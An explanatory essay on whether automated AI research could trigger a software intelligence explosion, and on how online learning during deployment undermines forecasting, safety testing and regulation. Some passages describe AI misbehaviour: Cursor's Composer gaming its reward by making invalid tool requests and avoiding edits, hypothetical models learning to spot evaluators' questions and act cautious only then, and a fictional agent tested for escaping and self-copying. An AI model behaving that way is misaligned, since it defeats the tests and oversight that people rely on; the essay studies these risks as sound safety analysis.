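Suppose a developer has an AI system that does research as well as its best staff, and can run 100,000 copies of it, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. The copies could read every result the company had recorded, work out which new ideas were most likely to succeed, and test those on models that train in an hour. Better tools would make every copy more capable the same day. A way to run the model with less computing power would free chips for more copies, which would find further improvements. If this feedback made AI progress faster and faster with a fixed number of chips, the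 result would be what researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

AI systems have already made modest improvements of this kind. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovered better algorithms and cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. For an intelligence explosion to follow, AI researchers would have to replace many experiments with thought and much retraining with software changes, and do the remaining retraining quickly.

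### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research needs both labour, meaning the work of human or AI researchers, and compute for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the total research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal and K and L both start at 1. AI systems then increase labour 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, F is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If σ is 1, F is the square root of K × L, or about 32.

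| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research effort after a 1,000-fold increase in labour |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Hardly any increase |
| 0.5 | About 2 times |
| 1 | About 32 times |
| 2.58 | About 330 times |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, because the researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. Software progress could then accelerate without limit only if discoveries made later ones easier to find, and in that case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

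They estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. This suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

But frontier models also grew enormously, and researchers may need larger experiments to learn about larger models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

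E = x × (research compute)/(compute for a frontier run)

If a company's research compute and the compute used in a frontier run both grow 100-fold, the company can run 100 times as many experiments of the old size but no more at frontier scale. When research compute is measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it allows, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

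The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. The first estimate falls to 0.89, just below the crucial value of 1, when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for OpenAI that year is that experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but the second estimate depends heavily on this ratio.

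The factor x in the second formula measures how much researchers can learn from experiments smaller than a frontier run. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs 1,000 times smaller, x is 1,000. A fixed x wouldn't change whether an explosion happens, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolation would keep raising x. Better forecasts of large runs would make research faster, because developers would need fewer large experiments.

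Some improvements may not show up in small experiments at all. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better pretraining algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing unless developers also increase T.

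Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find different improvements, but past data can't show how many of those exist.

### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

An AI researcher that knew how an experiment would turn out wouldn't need to run it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out that many ideas fail to improve a model's score, so skipping those experiments could save a lot of compute. A developer that could correctly skip nine out of ten experiments would learn as much as one that ran them all on ten times as many chips.

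AI systems were bad at predicting which research ideas would work quite recently. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), off-the-shelf models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were given descriptions of two research ideas and asked to pick the one that worked better on a set of benchmarks. They did no better than random guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes later attempts to train much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, specifically for this task.

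Newer frontier models do better at a related task. In one part of *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste, which includes the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, models predict the score an experiment will produce. Models have closed half the gap between simply assuming that each experiment will score the same as the last one and making the best achievable forecast, which is still imperfect because results are partly random. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

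Records of earlier experiments also help models rank new ideas and carry out automated research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 results from experiments that used over 171,000 GPU-hours. They span nine research settings, which cover pretraining, post-training and running finished models. When models could use knowledge from past experiments in the same setting, their rankings of new ideas improved by 0.27 on a correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. In repeated rounds of automated research with a fixed budget, this knowledge raised the best improvement they found by 15.8%, while knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

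Adding such records could help more than switching models or letting the same model reason for longer. This supports the idea that automated researchers could get more out of existing data than people do. But it also suggests that reasoning can't replace experiments for long, because much of the forecasts' accuracy comes from past experiments. Ideas unlike anything in the records are likely to be the hardest to judge.

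Automated researchers would also need to know which of their predictions to trust. Scale AI, a data company, tested this in other sciences with SciPredict, a set of 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers published after March 2025. The most accurate model listed, Gemini 3 Pro, got about 25% right. When models judged an outcome predictable without an experiment, they weren't reliably more likely to predict it correctly. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and a machine-learning score may be easier to predict than a chemical reaction. But an automated researcher with the same weakness would skip some experiments it needed.

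Even accurate forecasts of this kind concern scores on existing tests, so, like other extrapolations, they are of little use for predicting new abilities.

### Rewriting code and changing weights

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine much more intelligent than people could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Some later writers imagined an AI that would read its own source code, find the weaknesses, and write a better version of itself, which could do the same within minutes because editing a program takes very little time.

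That picture suits a program whose abilities are written in its code. In a traditional chess program, for example, someone can find the line that sets a bishop's value and change the number. A language model has no such line for most of what it can do. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and it would be much the same if the weights were random. An AI that rewrote this code could run faster or use fewer chips, but it would usually have to change its weights to learn a new skill. Nobody knows how to work out by hand which of hundreds of billions of weights to change, so developers train the model instead.

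AI systems can still rewrite much of the software around the weights, including the training program, the code that selects data, and the scaffold. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord estimates that an AI could redesign a scaffold in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips could take decades. He doubts that redesigning scaffolds could produce an intelligence explosion alone. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve for a while, but he thinks it would soon run out of useful changes if its weights stayed the same.

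### How much training an enhancement can replace

A post-training enhancement improves a finished model without new pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds: tools (such as a web browser), better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and new data generated for fine-tuning. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would need for the same improvement.

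The direct formula from Krajewski and colleagues can be used to express a software improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. Suppose a model scores 0.50 on a benchmark, and each tenfold increase in training compute halves −ln Q, where Q is the score. Five times the compute would raise the score to about 0.65, and 20 times would raise it to about 0.75. A better scaffold that raises the original model's score to 0.65 therefore has the same effect on that benchmark as five times the training compute.

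Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed helped as much as using more than 5 times the training compute, and some helped as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning a model for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers have increased training compute by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A single good enhancement could therefore match about a year's growth in training compute, at least on the tasks it helps with.

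But different enhancements help with different tasks, so developers can't just multiply the gains together. The study was also a review of published results, and the models it covered are now several generations old.

More recent results also vary widely. Better scaffolds greatly improved the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but didn't seem to help GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A scaffold may add less once a model has learned during training to use tools and check its own work.

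Estimates of total software progress, which includes improvements to pretraining and to later stages, vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues report that better pretraining algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3 a year. For total software progress, one estimate from 2025 puts the factor at 3.5 a year, and another from 2026 puts it at 10. If the larger figure is right, software changes outside pretraining matter about as much as those within it. But some of these changes, such as reinforcement learning, are themselves training runs.

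Enhancements also make forecasts based on training compute less reliable. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. An enhancement equivalent to five times as much training compute would make the model perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the tasks the enhancement helps with, but the model's training compute would hardly change.

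### How much retraining slows progress

If AI researchers find a much better way to pretrain models, somebody has to pretrain a new model to benefit from it. Tom Davidson, who also led the 2023 study of enhancements, wrote what he called a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), on how much this retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion.

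He measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Ignoring retraining, his median estimate is about five, although it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, each cycle has two steps, improving the software and then training a new model, and both must take half as long for the overall pace to double. Five doublings of efficiency halve the time for the first step. A sixth doubling lets a developer train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips. Acceleration therefore requires six doublings instead of five and takes about 20% longer.

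Retraining makes a larger difference if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If the pace of progress would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining would mean that efficiency had to double twice for the pace to double.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model that begins when AI has just automated all AI research. At that point, the best AI model has been trained with 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, and algorithms are improving about ten times as fast as they were in early 2025. In the version without retraining, all the compute from that run goes to research, and better algorithms immediately make the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to continued training. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the spreadsheet, which Davidson doesn't expect to happen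 in reality.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining after a 30-day initial run | Retraining after a 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the middle row, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16. In the top row, which is closer to Davidson's median estimate of five doublings, it lengthens the explosion from 8 months to 27. A 30-day initial run reduces the delay because the AI researchers benefit from their discoveries sooner.

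These delays are much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet starts with research suddenly becoming fully automated while training still takes 100 days. In the simpler calculation, developers gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when automation is complete. Developers who expect automation therefore have a reason to shorten their runs in advance.

Several of Davidson's assumptions affect the result. He assumes that developers can spread training over more chips without losing efficiency. If they can't, retraining would cause longer delays. In his spreadsheet, new training also adds to what the existing model has learned, which is closer to continually updating the weights than to starting again. Ege Erdil built a separate version in which developers train each model from scratch. However, Davidson leaves out more efficient ways to run models and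 other enhancements, which could make progress faster without any retraining. He also assumes that extra AI labour can keep producing better software on fixed compute, but Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle whether it can.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

Ord argues that models like this can exaggerate how explosive progress would be, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, AI researchers make an improvement, put it into use, and then start on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

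Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The cycles would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, for a total of 24 months. Capability would double infinitely many times within those 24 months and so become infinite.

If a cycle can't take less than one month, capability never becomes infinite. After the first four cycles, at 22.5 months, it would double once a month. Ord proves that capability stays finite with any minimum cycle time, however much each cycle improves the AI, because each cycle adds a finite amount and only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if cycle times shrink towards zero fast enough.

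He thinks that is very unlikely, because training, experiments and chip production all take some time. Davidson's calculation of six doublings assumes developers can keep halving the length of their runs, whereas Ord expects that length to reach a minimum. Progress could then speed up as AI systems took over people's work, continue at a fast but steady rate once cycles were as short as possible, and finally slow down as improvements ran out.

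Even with a minimum cycle time, progress could be too fast to manage. Capability that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Automated research in 2026

Developers report rapid growth in the use of AI for AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The figure comes from ratings of 378 task categories, weighted by the time staff spent on each. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

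Other measures that Cunningham and colleagues collected point the same way:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- The company compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had done so 50% of the time.
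- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and a company may use far more compute for coding because AI makes it easy to try unimportant ideas. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

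The capabilities of released models had not clearly begun to improve faster. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly what the earlier trend implied. If the pace had doubled from GPT-5's release, Astra would have scored about 182 instead of 167. Part of the gain from AI researchers may have only maintained the old pace as ideas became harder to find. A more recent acceleration might also not show up yet, since models take months to develop and release.

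Outside researchers have found clear weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, in which AI systems struggled both to choose what to do and to carry it out. An influential randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, but it tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current systems. In the developers' own tests, models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

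Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI's contribution to AI research was large enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute or staff. In their model, progress accelerates if the product of three quantities is above 1: the effect of research effort on algorithms, the effect of algorithms on AI capabilities, and the effect of those capabilities on research effort. They put the first at 1 and the second at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch index. The third would then have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

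Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Even if Anthropic's fourfold figure is right, each point raised productivity by only about 9% on average (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Feedback was therefore too weak for self-sustaining acceleration over that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and the recent figure could be higher than their average.

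Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, reached a less clear-cut result by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with each unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while improving only capability means developers have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

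Tadepalli estimated capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks. In the main estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If AI could do half the work today, one doubling would leave 20% for people and a second would leave 8%. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks resemble AI research and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, although models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

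Tadepalli then compared each kind of progress with the growth in research staff. A ratio above 1 means progress is fast enough for an explosion. The ratio was 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it covers only whether AI can replace human thinking. A shortage of either kind of compute could still prevent an explosion.

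Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and better data on it would help most. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much less compute their systems need each year to do the same work.

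### Forecasting when progress speeds up

Faster research would quickly make forecasts based on release dates unreliable. Pimpale and colleagues could predict benchmark scores from release dates because the pace of progress had been fairly steady. If that pace doubled, models would take only six months to reach the scores forecast for a year ahead.

Testing schedules would have the same problem. METR's template allows up to six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute between full tests. In the middle row of Davidson's table, software initially doubles about every 35 days. At that rate, effective compute would increase fourfold in 70 days and about 35-fold in six months, even without any acceleration. The fourfold rule would still limit the jump between tested models, but evaluators would have less and less time to test each one.

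AI researchers might also improve some parts of AI development much faster than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause growth spurts. If training consisted of two processes that each used half the compute, making one vastly more efficient would halve the total, but further progress would then be limited by the other. A forecaster who extended the trend from the middle of the spurt would predict far too much progress, while one who extended the trend from before it would predict too little.

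Ord thinks it would be hard to recognise an explosion while it was happening. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on conditions nobody has reached yet, such as how short cycles can become. Small differences in the measurements can also reverse the forecast. He suggests that governments require frontier developers to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

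But short cycles would make some forecasts easier. If developers trained a new model every month, each might differ less from the last than today's models do, and predictions are usually more accurate when the change is smaller. Automated researchers could also train a new ladder of small models whenever the design changed, at around 1% of the cost of the large run. A developer might then predict its next model better than it can now, but know less about the model it will have in a year.

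## Online learning: when there is no finished model to predict or test

If developers kept shortening the time between models, they might eventually stop producing separate models. In online learning, a model's weights change while people are using it, so Friday's model differs slightly from Monday's. There is no public evidence that any frontier model works this way yet. If one did, forecasts and tests would both be less useful, because each describes a model with particular weights.

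### What changes, how long it lasts and whom it affects

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. It finished training in January, so it knows nothing about a software library released in March. CodeBot could get this information in four ways:

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Who benefits |
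|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model is reading | Until the session ends | One user |
| Written memory | Notes stored outside the model | Until someone deletes or rewrites them | Anyone whose sessions can use the notes |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, in a separate run | Until a later run overwrites it | Everyone who gets the new version |
| Online learning | The weights, during use | Until a later update overwrites it | Everyone who shares those weights |

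Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can hold a million tokens in its context, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But the model has to read the material again in every new session.

Written memory lasts longer and can be sophisticated. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", in which an agent reviews its records between sessions, corrects mistakes and reorganises its notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent that wrote 413 notes did worse than one that wrote nine. The weights stay the same, so someone can delete a note that turns out to be harmful, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights.

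Companies still have good reasons to want the lessons stored in the model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out that a company pays to process the same documents again in every session, and that some expertise is hard to write down as rules. For example, an experienced employee's judgement may be visible only in hundreds of small corrections.

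### Why new learning damages old skills

The update rule is short:

θ_i = θ_{i−1} + Δ_i

Here θ_{i−1} is the model's weights before an update, Δ_i is the change it learns from the latest data, and θ_i is the new weights. An ordinary training run follows the same rule but has a last step, whereas in online learning i keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. It can happen in a network with only two weights, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights are 1, and the network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. Training it to answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, so its answer to the old question changes from 2 to 4.

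With w₁ set to 3 and w₂ set to −1, the model would answer both questions correctly. But x₂ is 0 in the new example, so training on that example alone never changes w₂. Training on both examples together would find these values, which is why researchers often mix old data with new. This method, called rehearsal, requires more computation for each update.

Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Making models larger doesn't seem to solve forgetting alone. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes rehearsing a model's experiences from real use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

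### Teaching a model twenty facts

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested forgetting by teaching 20 invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small LoRA adapter and merged it into the model's weights before starting on the next.

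Some of their questions required the model only to repeat a fact, and others required it to use one. For example, the model had to work out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The correct answer is no, because the cold would melt the container.

In one version of the experiment, the team trained the model on the same statement of each fact in two formats. In another, they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. Three versions of distillation, in which the model learns to answer as it would with the fact in its prompt, scored between 13% and 31%.

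The team then separated the effect of how the model learned a fact from the effect of what it learned afterwards. They taught it one fact, then ten others, and tested it on the first. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| How the model learned the original fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

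The way the model learned the original fact made no clear difference. Whether it remembered the fact depended almost entirely on the later training. So even a forecaster who knew everything about a model and its training to date couldn't predict which of its skills would survive the next ten updates.

Forgetting was also less complete than it appeared. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the fact's log-probability still kept 69% of the increase that came from learning it. So if a model no longer answers questions about a dangerous procedure, an evaluator can't assume that the knowledge is gone.

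These were isolated facts in a small model, and learning a skill such as debugging may work differently. But even with the better method, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier facts after 20 updates, and a model updated daily would go through 20 updates in less than three weeks.

### How far online learning has come

Google researchers have reported some of the most promising results on reducing forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a model that alternates between two phases, following training rules that people still set. While "awake", it holds new information in fast, short-term components. While "asleep", it stops taking input, moves that information into previously unused long-term weights, and trains on data it generates itself. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch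 The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another and lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones.

Behrouz and Mirrokni presented this group's earlier method in *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025). Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just made the model forget a little less, and that people still had to supply neatly packaged data. Other researchers have worked on the data problem. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training data and uses it to update its weights.

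*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) goes further by dispensing with training. In its experiment, an open model with 27 billion parameters had access to its own weights, its marked answers to mathematics problems and a programming workspace. The model could edit its weights directly and run itself to check the result. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Across eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves.

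Every session began with the original weights and the gains didn't accumulate, so this isn't continual learning yet. Nobody had reported an independent replication by late November 2026. But if the method works as reported, it weakens the usual assumption that only training can add a skill to a language model's weights.

The closest thing to online learning in a widely used product comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

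In a comparative test on real users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The method is still periodic retraining, since each version is fixed while people use it, but the periods are very short.

Publicly released frontier models have not gone this far. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that, as of December 2025, no company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, still describes deployed language models as largely static. The flagship models released that November were numbered versions, and Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge stops in June. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution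 to continual learning. These releases suggest that no such solution has reached customers, although developers could be using more advanced methods internally.

### A training run with no end

To use the Chinchilla formula, a developer needs to know the size of its model and how much text the model will train on. With online learning, the amount of data keeps growing, and the total compute depends on how long the developer keeps the model in service. The developer could still choose a date, such as the end of next year, and estimate how much compute the updates will have used by then.

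The content of the data is harder to forecast. Loss is a guide to capability only among models trained on the same data mixture, and users would now choose part of that mixture. Suppose a developer gives identical copies of a model to a hospital and a cybersecurity company, and each copy learns from the same number of tokens. A year later, the copies might differ greatly in their ability to find software flaws, even though their size and training compute are the same. To forecast that difference, someone would have to predict what each customer will do with the model.

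There would also be no final version to check the forecast against. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional near-future scenario in which a company called OpenBrain builds a model, Agent-2, that never really finishes training. Agent-2 learns from a growing collection of difficult tasks, and every day OpenBrain replaces its weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version produced. OpenBrain's safety team investigates whether Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped. The team's findings apply to the version it tested, which OpenBrain replaces the next day.

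In the story, Agent-2 learns mainly from tasks inside the company, which shows that online learning doesn't have to involve the public. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss most of that learning. The story isn't evidence that developers will build such a system.

### How test results expire

The Oxford essay starts from an assumption behind most safety testing, which is that the model people use is the model that evaluators tested. With a frozen model, this stays true until the next release. If CodeBot learns from its users, its test results gradually become less accurate. The essay describes three ways this could happen without anyone intending harm:

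- CodeBot works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss software flaws, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users occasionally object when it refuses a request, and those who do usually turn out to be legitimate. It learns to refuse less often, including when the user isn't legitimate.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and becomes more cautious only when it sees them.

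The model may also forget its safety training, because that training is stored in the same weights as its other skills. Constant testing isn't a complete solution, since a model that learns from everything it encounters could learn from the tests too. A developer could avoid that by testing a copy and then discarding it, but the original might still learn from other material how to recognise tests.

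The essay's examples are hypothetical, but Composer's training has shown that learning from users can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody planned. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

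### What happens to regulation

Wilf-Townsend argues that online learning would weaken laws that treat a model as a finished product. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law are one example. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, and each daily update uses another 10^22. If regulators count the updates, the model will reach the threshold after 500 days without any new release. But it could have learned something dangerous from a customer's laboratory in the first week, so compute would be an even worse guide to its capabilities than it is now.

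Audits and the rules on who pays for harm would have a similar problem. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully trains a model not to discriminate. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who uses it for months unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent probably couldn't have detected the change, and the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled what the model learned.

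This also complicates a popular alternative, regulating the companies that develop AI instead of individual models. A company can follow good procedures before release and still have little influence over what happens to its models afterwards. Regulators could monitor each customer's copy, but that might require them to see a lot of private information. They could also limit the kinds of changes that developers allow, if somebody finds a way to permit useful learning and prevent other changes.

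### A model tested monthly and updated daily

Suppose a developer updates a model every day and tests it on the first of each month. The developer's safety rule allows the model to comply with at most 2% of dangerous requests. On the day of the test, the model complies with 1%, and each update then multiplies that rate by 1.05. The rate passes 2% after 15 updates and reaches 4.3% after 30. The model would break the rule for about half the month before the developer found out at the next test.

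The developer would do better to compare each new version with the one that passed the full test, because 2,000 test requests per version would usually be enough to reveal a rise from 1% to 2%. Comparing each version with the previous day's wouldn't help much, because the changes are too small. The first update raises the rate from 1% to only 1.05%, and the developer would need more than 300,000 requests per version to distinguish that from chance.

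Steady drift is also easy to extrapolate. After a few months of similar results, the developer could predict when the model would reach 2% and test it before then. Sudden changes are much harder to handle. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious new problem, the chance of at least one in 30 updates is 26%, and earlier results don't show which update will introduce it.

### Testing updates and restoring old versions

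Developers who use online learning can still test new weights before they reach users. Every update is a small piece of training, and a developer can measure its compute and its effects. Cursor already collects its updates into batches and tests each one before release. The sleep method would also allow this testing, since the model pauses its work while it learns. For the self-editing model, the researchers want a person to approve every version it makes.

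If something goes wrong, a developer can restore a saved earlier version. Suppose the monthly test reveals a serious problem and the developer has kept all 30 daily versions. It could find the first bad version in about five tests by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range, as long as the problem persisted once it appeared. Restoring the version before it would discard anything useful the model had learned since, and wouldn't undo harm already done.

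This works well for one shared model but less well if customers have their own copies. Running a one-GPU-hour test on a million copies would take a million GPU-hours every time. A developer could test a sample, but it might miss the most dangerous copy, which might be one that an unusual customer had trained.

Another idea is to limit how far a model can drift from the version evaluators approved. The Oxford essay suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model drifts too far, and keeping a log of what it learned. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) restricts updates so that the released model file never changes, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and customers' tests all refer to that file. But a model that has learned something must answer some questions differently, so the unchanged file doesn't prove that the old results still apply.

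It is also hard to judge how far a model has changed. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Betley and colleagues showed that brief fine-tuning on insecure code can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. A limit on changes to the weights could therefore allow a large change in capability or behaviour. Limits based on test results would be better, but they cover only what someone thought to test.

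The Oxford essay suggests that interpretability could fill some of this gap. If researchers knew which 50 features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update, perhaps catching a change before it was visible in the model's behaviour. But existing methods mostly describe a fixed network, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track features as the weights change.

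### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The case for small updates depends on whether their effects are predictable. A company that already updates its model every few hours could find out by running a broad set of tests on 100 consecutive versions and having forecasters use the results from the first 50 to predict the rest. The tests should include dangerous capabilities and subjects that the company doesn't use to decide whether to release an update. If the forecasts were about as accurate as repeated tests of a single version, frequent updates would make prediction easier. Sudden changes in skills that the usual tests didn't cover would support the Oxford argument.

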